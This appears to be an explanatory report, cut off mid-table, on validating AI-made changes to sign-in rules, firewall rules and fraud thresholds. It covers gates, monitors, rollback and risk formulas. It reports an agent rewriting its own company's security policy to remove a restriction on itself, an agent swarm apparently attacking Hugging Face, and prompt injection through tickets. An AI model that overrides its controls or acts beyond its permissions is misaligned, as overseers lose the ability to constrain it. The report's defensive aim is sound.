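# Real-time independent validation of AI-driven changes to authentication, firewall and fraud-threshold settings

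## AI-made security changes and the limits of periodic audits

Real-time independent validation is a check on a change to a security setting, made by someone or something other than the maker of the change, and soon enough to stop or reverse the change before it does serious harm. Organisations have long relied on approval meetings, test environments and periodic audits to check such changes. AI systems now propose and write security changes, and in some settings apply them, so a bad change can reach a live system without a person having typed it. The term "AI-driven change" covers all these cases. The validator is the person, program or combination of the two that judges whether the change is acceptable.

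### What the three settings do

An authentication rule sets the proof of identity that a person or program must give to enter a system. A typical rule requires anyone who signs in to company email from a new laptop to type a password, then confirm the sign-in on a phone. If someone loosens the rule too much, for instance by removing the phone step for sign-ins from abroad, a thief can get in with only a stolen password. A rule that is too strict locks staff out of their work, possibly including the administrators who would have to fix it.

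A firewall rule sets which network traffic may pass between two places. An online shop might let anyone on the internet reach its web server, but let only the web server reach the customer database. A single extra line in the rules can open the database to the whole internet, and a missing line can stop the shop's sales by cutting the web server off from the database.

A bank's software scores each payment for how likely it is to be fraudulent, and the fraud threshold is the score at which the bank holds, questions or refuses the payment. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 80. If a $900 transfer to a new payee at three in the morning scores 84, the bank rings the customer. If the threshold were 90, the transfer would go through, along with every fraud that scores between 80 and 89. If it were 60, the bank would decline some honest customers' cards. A firewall rule that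 exposes a database is simply wrong, but any fraud threshold will let some fraud through or refuse some honest payments.

Loosening a setting permits something the system previously refused or challenged, and tightening does the reverse. Both can do damage, but attackers benefit mainly from settings that are too loose. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 incidents, states that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially enabled the attack in over 90% of them. That figure includes missing tools as well as wrong settings, and it does not single out AI-driven changes. The company also sells products meant to close such gaps.

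### How much the AI system does alone

AI systems can have three levels of autonomy over these changes. At the lowest level, the system recommends a change and a person makes it using their own credentials. At the middle level, the system prepares the change and has the technical permission to apply it, but waits for a person's approval. At the highest level, the system applies the change on its own, and people may learn of it from a log or an alert, or not at all.

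When an AI system moves from recommending changes to applying them after approval, it gains write access to the setting, although the difference looks small on screen because a person clicks a button in both cases. Approval is then the only safeguard between a wrong output and the live system, and it is itself a setting that somebody can switch off.

Daniel Kennedy of S&P Global (2026) saw a move up this scale between the 2025 and 2026 editions of RSAC, a large annual security conference in San Francisco. The theme shifted from assistants that worked through a chat window to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks themselves and whose errors can be destructive actions on live systems.

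Actual use lags behind the conference programme. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 50% of organisations were piloting agentic AI and 24% had it in production. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Cisco, which sells controls for agents, found 85% of the enterprise customers it surveyed had pilots and only 5% had agents in production. Both surveys count agents doing any kind of work, so neither shows which degree of automation is common for sign-in rules, firewall rules or fraud thresholds. But a firm with no agent in production cannot have one changing its security settings unsupervised, so the figures suggest that this was happening at a minority of the surveyed firms at most. Respondents may not have counted older automation, such as fraud software that retunes its own threshold, as an agent.

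For the individual settings, the 2026 record consists mostly of vendors describing their own products.

- **Authentication.** Products exist at both ends of the scale. Microsoft's Conditional Access agent suggests sign-in policies to administrators, while "predictive shielding" in Microsoft Defender adjusts access policies during an active attack, according to VentureBeat's comparison of vendors, apparently without waiting for approval.
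- **Firewalls.** Olivier Schraner, chief security advisor at Microsoft, predicted in October 2026 that agents would take on the round-the-clock monitoring, patching and configuration work that human teams cannot keep up with, as ITPro's *This will be a major revamp of almost everything we do* (2026) reported. This is a forecast from a company that sells such agents, and configuration covers far more than firewall rules.
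- **Fraud.** S&P Global mentions Charm, a start-up that uses agents to combat fraud, but does not say whether those agents move thresholds.

None of these accounts gives the number of customers. Judging by the low production figures, recommendation and approval are probably still the usual arrangements for all three settings.

### A security policy that an agent rewrote

One widely retold case of an AI-driven change going wrong comes from a keynote at RSAC on 24 March 2026 by George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, a security company whose products track what AI agents do. The conference listing, RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), advertises "three critical failures happening now" and a framework for deploying AI. Its abstract does not describe the failures, so the details rest on press accounts, which differ.

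In VentureBeat's version, the agent belonged to the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company. It lacked the permission it needed to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. No attacker had compromised it, every identity check passed, and the company noticed the change by accident. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) gives a different account, in which a company gave its security policy to an agent as input and the agent soon changed the text so that the guardrails no longer restricted it. This is closer to evasion than VentureBeat's account of a repair that exceeded its limits. A later VentureBeat article (2026) calls the action "catastrophic", although the earlier one mentions no damage.

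Neither outlet names the company or says which restriction the agent removed, and Kurtz has a product to sell. The story cannot show how often such incidents happen, but the mechanism it describes is ordinary enough to take seriously. Identity checks establish who is acting and whether that account may edit the policy. They do not compare the new policy with the old one, so a harmful edit by an authorised account passes. Catching such an edit requires a gate, a point every change must pass through before it reaches the live system, and the gate works only if the agent cannot edit it. VentureBeat judged in March 2026 that no vendor shipped a product that detects an agent rewriting the policy that governs its own behaviour. It advised companies to list every agent with write access to security policies, identity settings or firewall rules, and to flag any that can modify controls on itself.

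OpenAI has provided stronger evidence that advanced agents sometimes act outside their authorised scope. In an August 2026 technical report, it concluded that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026), Kurtz argued in September that security tools had not stopped the agents and that their limited goal had prevented a worse outcome.

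### Why waiting for a person is costly

A company could hold every change until a person has read it. The main argument against this is the speed of attackers, which incident-response firms measure.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In some attacks, one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, which carries out the ransomware attack or similar operation. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. An analyst could once have left an alert for a few hours, but now the second group may already have what it needs when the alert appears.

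The 22 seconds measures one step of an attack, the hand-off of access, although an article from ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security managers, presents it as the length of a whole attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that the hand-off pattern appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Not all intruders move quickly. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14, and for espionage it was 122 days.

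Two other vendors measure later stages of an intrusion. CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, which runs from the first access to the attacker's move onto a second machine. Its February Global Threat Report put the 2025 average for criminal groups at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before, according to a press release reprinted by KBI.Media (*Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, 2026). These figures are not interchangeable, since each firm measures between different events and sees only its own clients.

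This speed does not necessarily come from AI. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. That may have changed since. In August 2026 a Palo Alto Networks executive described a live investigation in which an attacker's agents had exploited 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths within ten hours, which he thought would have taken human attackers a couple of weeks (IT Brew, *CrowdStrike CEO*). This is a single case, described by a vendor before the investigation had ended. For a defender deciding how long a firewall change can wait for approval, though, the speed of attacks matters more than whether AI caused it. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in its August Threat Hunting Report that China-linked groups were exploiting critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours of the first public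 demonstration. A company that approves firewall changes at a weekly meeting would wait three and a half days on average before blocking the route.

At a conference in Munich in October 2026, Schraner concluded that mandatory human approval cancels the speed advantage of using agents for security. Monica Verma, a security adviser and former chief information security officer, gave ITPro another reason to doubt mandatory approval. One company made its engineers manually approve every change from their AI coding tools, and they grew so tired of it that they taped down the enter key. This let the tools apply changes without human review while the approval step formally remained in place.

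Verma argued that because the models behind agents are probabilistic, verification has to come from outside the agent, either from another AI system or from monitoring that the agent cannot tamper with. The evidence supports her remedy better than it supports making all changes faster. Fast attacks are a reason to let a program block an address or demand a second proof of identity within seconds, but not a reason to rush a change that opens a database.

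### Validation, monitoring and audit

Validation assesses whether a particular change does what its maker intended, whether it does anything else, and whether it should go live or stay live. Monitoring tracks the running system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, whether or not a setting has changed. An audit reviews a past period to establish whether the controls existed, worked and left evidence.

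If a proposed firewall change would open a database to the internet by mistake, a validator checks it against the requirement that the database stay unreachable, and blocks it. If the change goes live instead, monitoring picks up unfamiliar connections to the database some time later, and an auditor finds the open rule, or a record of it, at the next review. The boundaries between these methods depend on timing as much as on tools, so a monitor that is too slow is effectively an audit. Schraner complained that many SIEMs, the systems that collect and search a company's security logs, have become "almost forensic tools" that show people what happened when it is already too late.

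"Real time" therefore has no fixed length. Let *t*₁ be the time from the moment a change goes live until the validator rejects it, *t*₂ the time needed to restore the old setting, and *h* the time until serious harm. Validation after release counts as real-time only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ < *h*.

If nobody can make the left side small enough, the check has to come before the change goes live.

For a fraud threshold, *h* can be fairly long, because losses build up payment by payment. If a loosened threshold lets through an extra $2,000 of fraud an hour and the bank regards $10,000 as serious, *h* is five hours. Removing the phone step from a sign-in rule leaves much less time. An attacker who already holds a stolen password can enter at once and, at CrowdStrike's average breakout time, reach a second machine 29 minutes later. A monitor that runs every fifteen minutes, followed by a ten-minute restoration,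 would just fit within that average. That combination would be far too slow for the 27-second case, and an average of 29 minutes implies that many intrusions are faster. A change that tightens security can also do harm immediately, for example by locking out every employee from the first sign-in of the morning.

Many organisations do not know their own *t*₂. In an ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes. Halting the system also does not reverse the changes it has already made to settings.

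### What a half-yearly review misses

If an auditor inspects the live settings every 182 days, recognises every fault and has it corrected the same day, a fault that appears at a random time and lasts until someone removes it will stay live for up to 182 days, and 91 days on average. About five in six such faults will last more than 30 days. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes, and the chance that an audit takes place within 72 minutes after the fault appears is 1 in 3,640.

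Short-lived faults mostly escape. If a fault lasts *d* days and the reviews are *P* days apart, with *d* smaller than *P*, the chance that it is present on the day of a review is *d*/*P*. For a fault that lasts two days this is 2/182, or about 1.1%. An AI system that changes settings often could open and close many such gaps in half a year, and if it made 50 of them at independent random moments, the chance that the review would find none present is 0.989⁵⁰, about 58%. More frequent reviews help in proportion:

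| Days between reviews | Average life of a lasting fault | Chance that a two-day fault is present at a review |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | 91 days | 1.1% |
| 91 | 45.5 days | 2.2% |
| 30 | 15 days | 6.7% |
| 7 | 3.5 days | 28.6% |
| 1 | 12 hours | 100% |

Even the daily review leaves a lasting fault open for twelve hours on average, ten times the 72 minutes.

All these figures assume a perfect auditor, which makes them too optimistic. If each review misses a given fault with probability *m*, the fault's average life becomes *P*/2 + *P* × *m*/(1 − *m*). With a 20% miss rate and reviews 182 days apart, the average is 91 + 45.5 = 136.5 days. The formula also assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the fault, but an auditor who uses the same checklist every time may keep missing it.

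Auditors can learn more from the record of changes than from a snapshot, because the record, if it has been kept, still shows a two-day fault after the fault has ended. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs, and warns that it leaves organisations unable to see how a long intrusion began. If reviews are 182 days apart and logs are kept for 90, a change made at a random time has a slightly less than even chance (90/182) of still being on record at the next review. A complete record lets the auditor establish what happened and who is responsible, but by the time of the review the two-day fault has been over for three months on average.

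## Deciding which changes must wait for a check

Because periodic audits come too late, changes have to be checked on their way to the live system. Some cannot wait for a full examination, so an organisation has to decide in advance which changes will wait, for how long, and how to handle the rest.

### The path of one change

Suppose an AI system proposes letting a new reporting server read the customer database. It sends a request to the gate and makes no changes itself. The gate records the current and proposed firewall rules so that a reviewer can see the exact difference and an operator can restore the old rules later. The AI system also states the purpose of the change, here to let one named server reach the database on one port. The validator compares the difference with that purpose and tests the invariants, the rules that must hold after every change, such as "the database is never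 reachable from the internet". It then accepts the change, refuses it or requests more evidence. If it accepts, a separate program writes the new rules to the firewall, reads them back and confirms that they match the approved version.

An approved change can still be applied wrongly. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes three such failures: an agent presents a valid approval but swaps in a different target, two tasks use the same approval at once, or an agent repeats a change that has already taken effect because the reply was lost. Their design issues a signed permission for one exact action on one exact target. The permission works once, and only while the target is still in the state that the approval assumed. If the reply is lost, the permission cannot be reused, and the system queries the target instead of trying again. In a test with 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions,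 each permission worked exactly once, though the test ran on a single machine and was not connected to a real system.

Approvals also need to expire. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent must collect signed statements from three separate systems before releasing software, covering the tests, the code review and a security scan. Each statement names the intended action and has an expiry time, so the agent cannot save it for a different change.

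A correctly signed change can still be bad. When He and Yu gave their system a deliberately permissive policy, it authorised an undesirable action with all the required records in order.

### Keeping write access away from the AI system

A gate is useful only if the AI system cannot bypass it. The usual standard is the reference monitor, a principle from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. According to *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026), the monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked and reviewable. In practice, "reviewable" means small enough for people to verify.

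The AI system must therefore hold no credential that lets it write directly to the firewall, the identity system or the fraud engine. Otherwise it could bypass the gate, perhaps only because the direct route is quicker. An attacker can also plant instructions in a support ticket or log that the AI system reads (indirect prompt injection), and identity checks would not stop the resulting change.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies this to Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many machines. The agent has no network route to the interface that controls the machines, and only the tools behind the gate hold the credentials. A second set of rules inside the interface blocks certain changes from any agent account, so a stolen credential does not give full access. The design has not yet been tested with measurements.

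How well a gate works can depend on where it is placed. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested an agent that had to log a successful verification before it wrote any data. Without enforcement, 4.3% of its writes came too early. A rule tied to the workflow phase left the figure at 4.4% and cut task success from 46% to 20%. A rule on every tool that writes data reduced early writes to zero out of 467, with task success at 49%. The cost per task rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 US cents.

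Protection from tampering covers the gate's rules and logs as well as its code. The code's size matters because people have to read it, and the security core in *CONTINUITY* (2026), at 1,523 lines, is short enough for a careful reviewer to get through. In its tests, the harmful action also went through when it took a direct path around the gate, even though every part of the gate was working correctly. *Agenra* (2026) goes further by putting the decision in a core with mathematically proved properties, but the proofs do not cover the surrounding software or human judgement. The core can check that an approval exists, but not whether the reviewer was right to give it.

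An operator can test whether changes can bypass the gate. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends trying to make a change directly with the agent's actual credentials, then stopping the gate and confirming that no other process can make the change either.

### Before, during or after

A validator can check a change before it goes live, during a limited release to a few users or machines, or after full release, with rollback to the setting's last accepted state.

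Only checking a change before it takes effect can prevent all the harm, but this delays good changes too. The check also only predicts what the change will do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI systems that run networks, calls the boundary between proposal and execution a "verification wall". A change that passes it satisfies only the written rules, and may still fail because of stale evidence, a defect in the checker or a part of the network that nobody modelled.

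A limited release lets operators observe a change's effects instead of predicting them, though it exposes the first group to some harm. It helps only if that group triggers the fault. A Google Cloud outage in June 2025, which did not involve AI, shows how this can fail. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), Google had released new code for checking usage policies to one region at a time, and nothing broke because the fault needed a policy change to trigger it. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* describes how, two weeks later, somebody made such a change, adding a policy with blank fields, and the checking service went into a crash loop. Google had not staged the policy change as it had the code. A copy of the report on the status page of Ventrata, a customer, adds that policy data spread around the world almost instantly.

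Checking a change after it is applied causes no delay, but a bad change leaves everyone exposed until it is reversed. This approach suits changes whose effects end when the old setting is restored. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security operations, lets its agent take only reversible actions without human approval, and the agent must attach an undo script to each action it proposes. Wiping data or destroying a credential needs explicit human authorisation.

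The gate can also defer its decision. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor that can only approve or reject must err by either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. The paper's monitor can hold an action while the agent continues provisionally, and must tell the agent if it later rejects the action. This does not work when the agent needs the action's result to continue.

### Sorting changes by risk

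Four properties help determine whether a change must wait for a check: whether it loosens or tightens security, how many people or systems it affects, whether somebody can undo its effects, and what harm waiting would cause.

| Change | Direction and reach | Can the effects be undone? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one hostile address for an hour | Tightening, narrow | Yes | Apply after automatic checks, with an expiry |
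| Remove the phone step for contractors | Loosening, medium | Not if a thief gets in | Hold |
| Require a security key from all staff today | Tightening, wide | Not if administrators lose access too | Hold |
| Raise the fraud threshold from 80 to 82 on one card | Loosening, narrow | Lost money may not return | Limited release |

These treatments are defaults, and some developers are stricter. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system for AI coding agents that keeps payment logic, permission logic and traffic changes outside the agents' own authority.

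Changes that tighten security should be held for a check as well as those that loosen it, because tightening can lock out legitimate users. If a company requires every employee to register a phone before signing in, but registration itself requires signing in, no new employee can sign in. A language model made the same mistake in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which used it to turn written policies into enforceable rules. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it.

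Other tightening changes block customers. If a bank handles 100,000 honest payments a day and 2% of them score between 60 and 79, lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 stops 2,000 of them. Isolating a suspicious machine on a network can cut off the only server that handles sign-ins. *SENTINEL-RL* runs each containment action on a simulated copy of the network to catch such errors.

### When a check is worth the wait

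For changes that the defaults do not settle, the organisation can compare the expected loss that a check prevents with the cost of the delay. It should hold the change if

P(bad) × P(caught) × loss > delay cost per minute × minutes.

P(bad) is the chance that the change is harmful, and P(caught) is the chance that the check would detect a harmful change. Suppose 2% of such changes are harmful, the check catches 80% of those, and a harmful change costs £200,000. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.80 × £200,000 = £3,200. If delay costs £500 a minute, the break-even point is £3,200 / £500 = 6.4 minutes. The change should therefore wait for a three-minute check. If the check takes ten minutes, the change goes live at once with an automatic expiry, and the validator examines it afterwards.

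The expiry might be fifteen minutes. If the validator accepts the change before then, the new setting becomes permanent. If it rejects the change or doesn't respond in time, the old setting returns. An expiry on a block needs more care, because restoring the old setting lets the attacker back in.

The "loss" in the formula is the harm done before a later check could reverse the change. In the example, all £200,000 is lost at once, as when an intruder copies a database. If a loosened fraud threshold loses £2,000 an hour, only about £330 is lost during a ten-minute check after release, so there is little reason to hold the change first. The formula also leaves out the cost of good changes that the validator wrongly stops. If it stops 5% of them and each costs £2,000 to sort out, holding a change costs a further 0.98 × 0.05 × £2,000 = £98 on average.

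Automatic checks are usually so quick that the formula hardly matters. Yu and colleagues found that their gate took an average of three microseconds to decide on an action. Simulated conversations averaged 21.3 seconds with the gate and 37.1 seconds when a language model instead read the whole conversation before each decision. An organisation can therefore run its fixed rules before every change and use the formula only for slower checks, such as review by a person or replay, which runs recorded traffic or payments through the new setting.

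All the inputs in the worked example are illustrative, and in practice P(bad) is often the least certain. With the other figures unchanged, the result depends heavily on it:

| P(bad) | Value of the check | Longest wait worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £800 | 1.6 minutes |
| 1% | £1,600 | 3.2 minutes |
| 2% | £3,200 | 6.4 minutes |
| 5% | £8,000 | 16 minutes |

A short record of success is not enough to justify skipping the check. After 50 changes without a bad one, the true rate of bad changes could still plausibly be almost 6% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate even the ten-minute check is worth the wait. The organisation would need about 320 clean changes in a row to rule out a rate of 0.94%, the point at which the three-minute check becomes worthwhile. The count should start again when the AI system changes.

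When the inputs are this uncertain, the organisation should calculate with both the lowest and highest plausible values. If both give the same answer, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If the answers differ, the organisation should hold changes whose harm would be permanent and apply the others with a short expiry. It should hold any change that could cause a ruinous loss, regardless of the average outcome.

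An attacker who can plant text in a ticket can make a harmful change look urgent. The organisation should therefore estimate the harm from delaying a change using its own monitoring, not the request.

### Many small changes that add up

A gate may allow an AI system to raise the fraud threshold by up to two points at a time. If the system raises it by one point a day, the threshold goes from 80 to 90 in ten days and the gate never blocks a change. To prevent this, the gate should compare each new setting with the last fully reviewed one as well as with the current one. If it allows a total rise of three points from the reviewed setting, it would block the fourth increase.

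The monitor needs the same memory to enforce limits on total quantities. In an example from David and colleagues, a security-testing agent is allowed 10,000 web requests, so the monitor has to count every request since the start of the job. If the count reset each hour, the agent could exceed the limit by spreading its requests over several hours.

Changes that are each permissible may also be dangerous in combination. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to select unreviewed software and to direct customer traffic to the software it selects. Doing both without a review in between exposes customers to unreviewed software. A check that keeps no record of earlier steps cannot distinguish this sequence from a safe one in which the software was reviewed before receiving traffic.

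Zhu and Wang built a monitor that tracks the whole sequence and checks each change again as it is applied, in case the policy or the system has changed since approval. They tested it on 48 sequences that gradually led to forbidden outcomes and 48 harmless counterparts. The monitor prevented every forbidden outcome and let all the harmless sequences finish. A simpler monitor that tracked only the order of events missed 11 cases, in which the problem was something else, such as outdated information or the resources involved. The cases came from a small, fully specified environment, so the perfect score does not carry over to a live network.

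Simultaneous changes are even harder to handle. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three machines and needs two. Two agents each get approval to take a different machine offline. Each approval is reasonable at the time, but if both agents go ahead, the service fails. Single-use permissions do not prevent this, because each agent uses its own. The gate would have to reserve the spare capacity for one agent before it processed the other's request.

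### When the validator is down

If the validator stops working, the gate can block all changes or let them through unchecked. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, prefer to block them, and admit that an outage in the checking system then becomes an outage for every agent that depends on it. They work for a company that builds such a system. Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes also blocks an agent's change when the policy check cannot run.

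Google drew the opposite lesson from its June 2025 outage. The service that crashed checked ordinary customer requests, and its failure made it harder for Google to authorise them, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis June 12 2025*. Google then promised to make the service fail open, so that requests would still get through when a check failed, Cybersecurity News reported.

Both positions make sense because the two systems check different things. If a gate for setting changes refuses everything, the old settings stay in force and customers can still sign in and pay, whereas a check on every customer request that does the same stops the whole service. Refusal is therefore the better default for changes to security settings. The main exception is an urgent protective change, which the organisation can prepare for by letting a separate, simpler program apply a short list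 of reversible actions, such as blocking an address for an hour.

A validator can also fail silently. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their own verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed that it was ready. The status was based only on the absence of errors, and a disconnected component produces no errors. A recent correct refusal is better evidence that a validator is working. The operator can test for this every day by submitting a seeded fault, which is a deliberately bad change that the validator should refuse.

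### Emergency routes that become normal

Every gate needs a fast route for urgent changes, and people will find it convenient for other changes too. An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, began this way on 5 December 2025, without any AI involvement. Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect its customers against a serious software vulnerability. An internal testing tool did not support the new setting, so engineers switched the tool off through a global configuration system that had no gradual release, although the tool did not affect customers and switching it off was not urgent. TechInformed reported that the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served.

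The emergency route should therefore be faster than the ordinary one but more restricted. It can require a separate credential that only a few people hold, allow only listed actions, and reverse each change automatically unless the validator accepts it within a fixed time. The fixed rules that take microseconds can run on this route too. The organisation should also count how often people use it. If emergency changes rise from 2% to 30% of the total, either the normal check is too slow or people are avoiding it, like the staff who taped down the enter key to approve every AI change.

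### Rules drafted by a language model

The owners of a service know what must stay true of it, and security staff can turn that knowledge into precise rules for the gate to enforce. Neither the AI system nor the team that runs it should be able to edit these rules, and any change to them should itself wait for a check. Translating long policy documents into rules is tedious, so organisations will want a language model to do the drafting.

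In NOMOS, published in October 2026, Yu and colleagues had a 26-billion-parameter model draft rules from the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. A program that used no AI then checked whether each rule could work. It found structural defects in 29 of the 79 airline rules and 7 of the 53 retailer rules. Some of the defective rules required information that the action did not contain, and others required the customer's approval just to look something up.

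In a separate experiment with the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 rules for the airline and 3 of the 5 for the retailer could not function. A larger commercial model made the same kinds of mistakes, including a rule that would have refused every action in the airline system.

Some rules are well formed but misstate the policy. One policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, and the model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations (95.9%).

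With the repaired rules in force, the share of data-changing actions that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. These shares were measured with a separate, hand-written set of rules. Under a more lenient reading of when a customer has confirmed an action, the starting figures were 36.8% and 13.6%, so part of the improvement depends on interpretation. Of the retailer's 40 remaining violations, 21 broke two policy clauses that the model had never turned into rules, and checking the drafted rules cannot reveal such omissions.

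The hand-written rules also contained a mistake. The airline's policy forbade changes to the cheapest flights but allowed cabin upgrades, which both rule sets wrongly blocked. Comparing the two sets could not reveal the mistake because both contained it.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to draft rules. A solver, a program that searches systematically for contradictions and gaps, then looked for cases where the rules would break a stated security requirement, and administrators reviewed the result. The tests used two collections of simulated office, banking and similar tasks, in which attackers hid instructions in the material the agent read. Half of the attack cases were used to develop the rules and half to test them, with four different models acting as the agent.

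On the first collection, AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 3.1% to 6.9% of cases without protection and in none with it. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, protection reduced the attack success rate from between 3.6% and 11.1% to 0.7% or less. In most cases, the protected agents also completed less of their ordinary work. The largest drop was on AgentDyn, where one model's completion rate fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same model rules developed on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but it completed only 10.0% of the AgentDyn tasks.

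NOMOS shows a similar trade-off. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero. Ordinary task success fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though the sample was small enough that this drop could be due to chance. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent still made a payment prompted by the attacker, which the rules allowed because the customer had paid the recipient before. In the workplace-messaging tasks, repairing one rule stopped the remaining successful attacks but also cut ordinary task success from 57.1% to 14.3%.

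Neither study tested changes to sign-in rules, firewalls or fraud thresholds, so their percentages do not predict how well a gate for those settings would work. The results do show that a low rate of successful attacks proves little by itself, because a gate that blocks every change would also achieve it. An organisation that uses drafted rules should test them on its own past changes, both good and bad, and measure the miss rate (the share of bad changes that get through) and the false-block rate (the share of good changes that the gate stops).

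The wording of a rule also affects what happens when information is missing. If the list fails to load, "Block the change if the address is on the hostile list" lets the change through, while "Allow the change only if the address is on the approved list" blocks it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for confirmations and authorisations, and it is safer for any change that loosens a setting.

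## Checking a firewall change

Firewall rules are the easiest of the three kinds of setting to check exactly, because a program can work out from the rules alone which traffic they would permit. A validator can therefore examine a proposed change before it takes effect on the live network.

### Rules and their order

A basic firewall permits or denies each packet based on five fields in its header: the source address, the destination address, the protocol and two port numbers, which identify the programs at each end. A rule set is therefore a function that returns permit or deny for every possible combination of values in those fields. With the older 32-bit internet addresses (IPv4), the five fields hold 104 bits, so there are 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, possible combinations.

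The firewall reads its rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, express this as a formula. For an ordered list of rules *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, the firewall handles header *h* with rule *S*ₖ, where

*k* = min { *i* : *S*ᵢ matches *h* }.

The last rule denies everything, so some rule always matches.

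Suppose a rule set permits one office to reach a database and then denies everyone else. If an AI system adds a permit rule for a second office below the deny rule, the new rule has no effect, because the firewall checks the rules in order and stops at the deny rule. The new rule would work if it were placed above the deny rule.

Such overlaps are common. Mondal and colleagues found that 37.7% of the 11,088 access lists (the rule lists on routers and firewalls) in a university network contained at least one pair of rules where one allowed a packet that the other blocked. Many of these pairs were a general rule and a narrow exception to it, and without them the share was 18.6%. In a large cloud network, 69 of the 237 lists they examined had overlaps, and one had more than 100 overlapping pairs.

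### Grouping headers into classes

No tool could test 2 × 10³¹ headers one by one, but the rules treat most of them alike. *Delta-net* (Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad, 2017) illustrates this with two rules. The higher-priority rule drops packets for addresses 10 and 11, and the other forwards packets for addresses 0 to 15. The edges of the two ranges divide the addresses into three groups, or header classes: 0–9, 10–11 and 12–15. All the addresses in a class get the same treatment, so a tool can handle each class as a single item.

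A new rule adds at most two edges, and therefore at most two classes. In the study's largest data set, about 125 million rules produced only 563,480 classes.

Those rules match on the destination address alone. A firewall rule usually restricts several fields at once, so its classes are multidimensional boxes rather than ranges on a line, and overlapping boxes can split into many more pieces. Horn and colleagues note that checking which traffic can reach which destination is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes manageable when the devices match only on blocks of addresses.

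*VERCEL* (Singh, Sharma and Gumaste, 2024) models filtering by giving each class of packets a position in a list of ones and zeros. If packets from three classes arrive at a firewall, the list is (1, 1, 1). A firewall that blocks the second class has the list (1, 0, 1). Multiplying the two lists position by position gives (1, 0, 1), the traffic that continues to the next device. A class can reach its destination along that path if its position still holds a 1 at the end.

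### Two kinds of check

An invariant check tests the new rules against a standing rule. Let *P*₁ be the set of headers that the new rules permit, and *F* the set that the standing rule forbids. The change passes if the two sets have nothing in common:

*P*₁ ∩ *F* = ∅.

A relational check compares the new rules with the old ones to establish whether only the intended traffic changed. Let *P*₀ be the traffic that the old rules permit and *I* the traffic that the change is supposed to permit. The change must meet two conditions:

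(*P*₁ − *P*₀) − *I* = ∅ and *I* ⊆ *P*₁.

The first means that all the newly permitted traffic was intended. The second means that the change works, and it would catch the permit rule placed below the deny rule. If the change is not meant to remove access, the validator should also require *P*₀ ⊆ *P*₁, so that nobody loses access by accident.

Suppose only the addresses in 10.1.2.0/24 may reach a database. The "/24" means that the first 24 of the 32 bits are fixed, which leaves 256 addresses. Somebody asks the AI system to add 10.1.4.0/24, another 256 addresses. It adds 10.1.0.0/16 instead, a single line that covers both blocks but fixes only 16 bits and so admits 65,536 addresses. The edges of the three blocks give the following classes:

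| Source addresses | Number | Old rules | New rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1.0.0 to 10.1.1.255 | 512 | Deny | Permit | Unintended |
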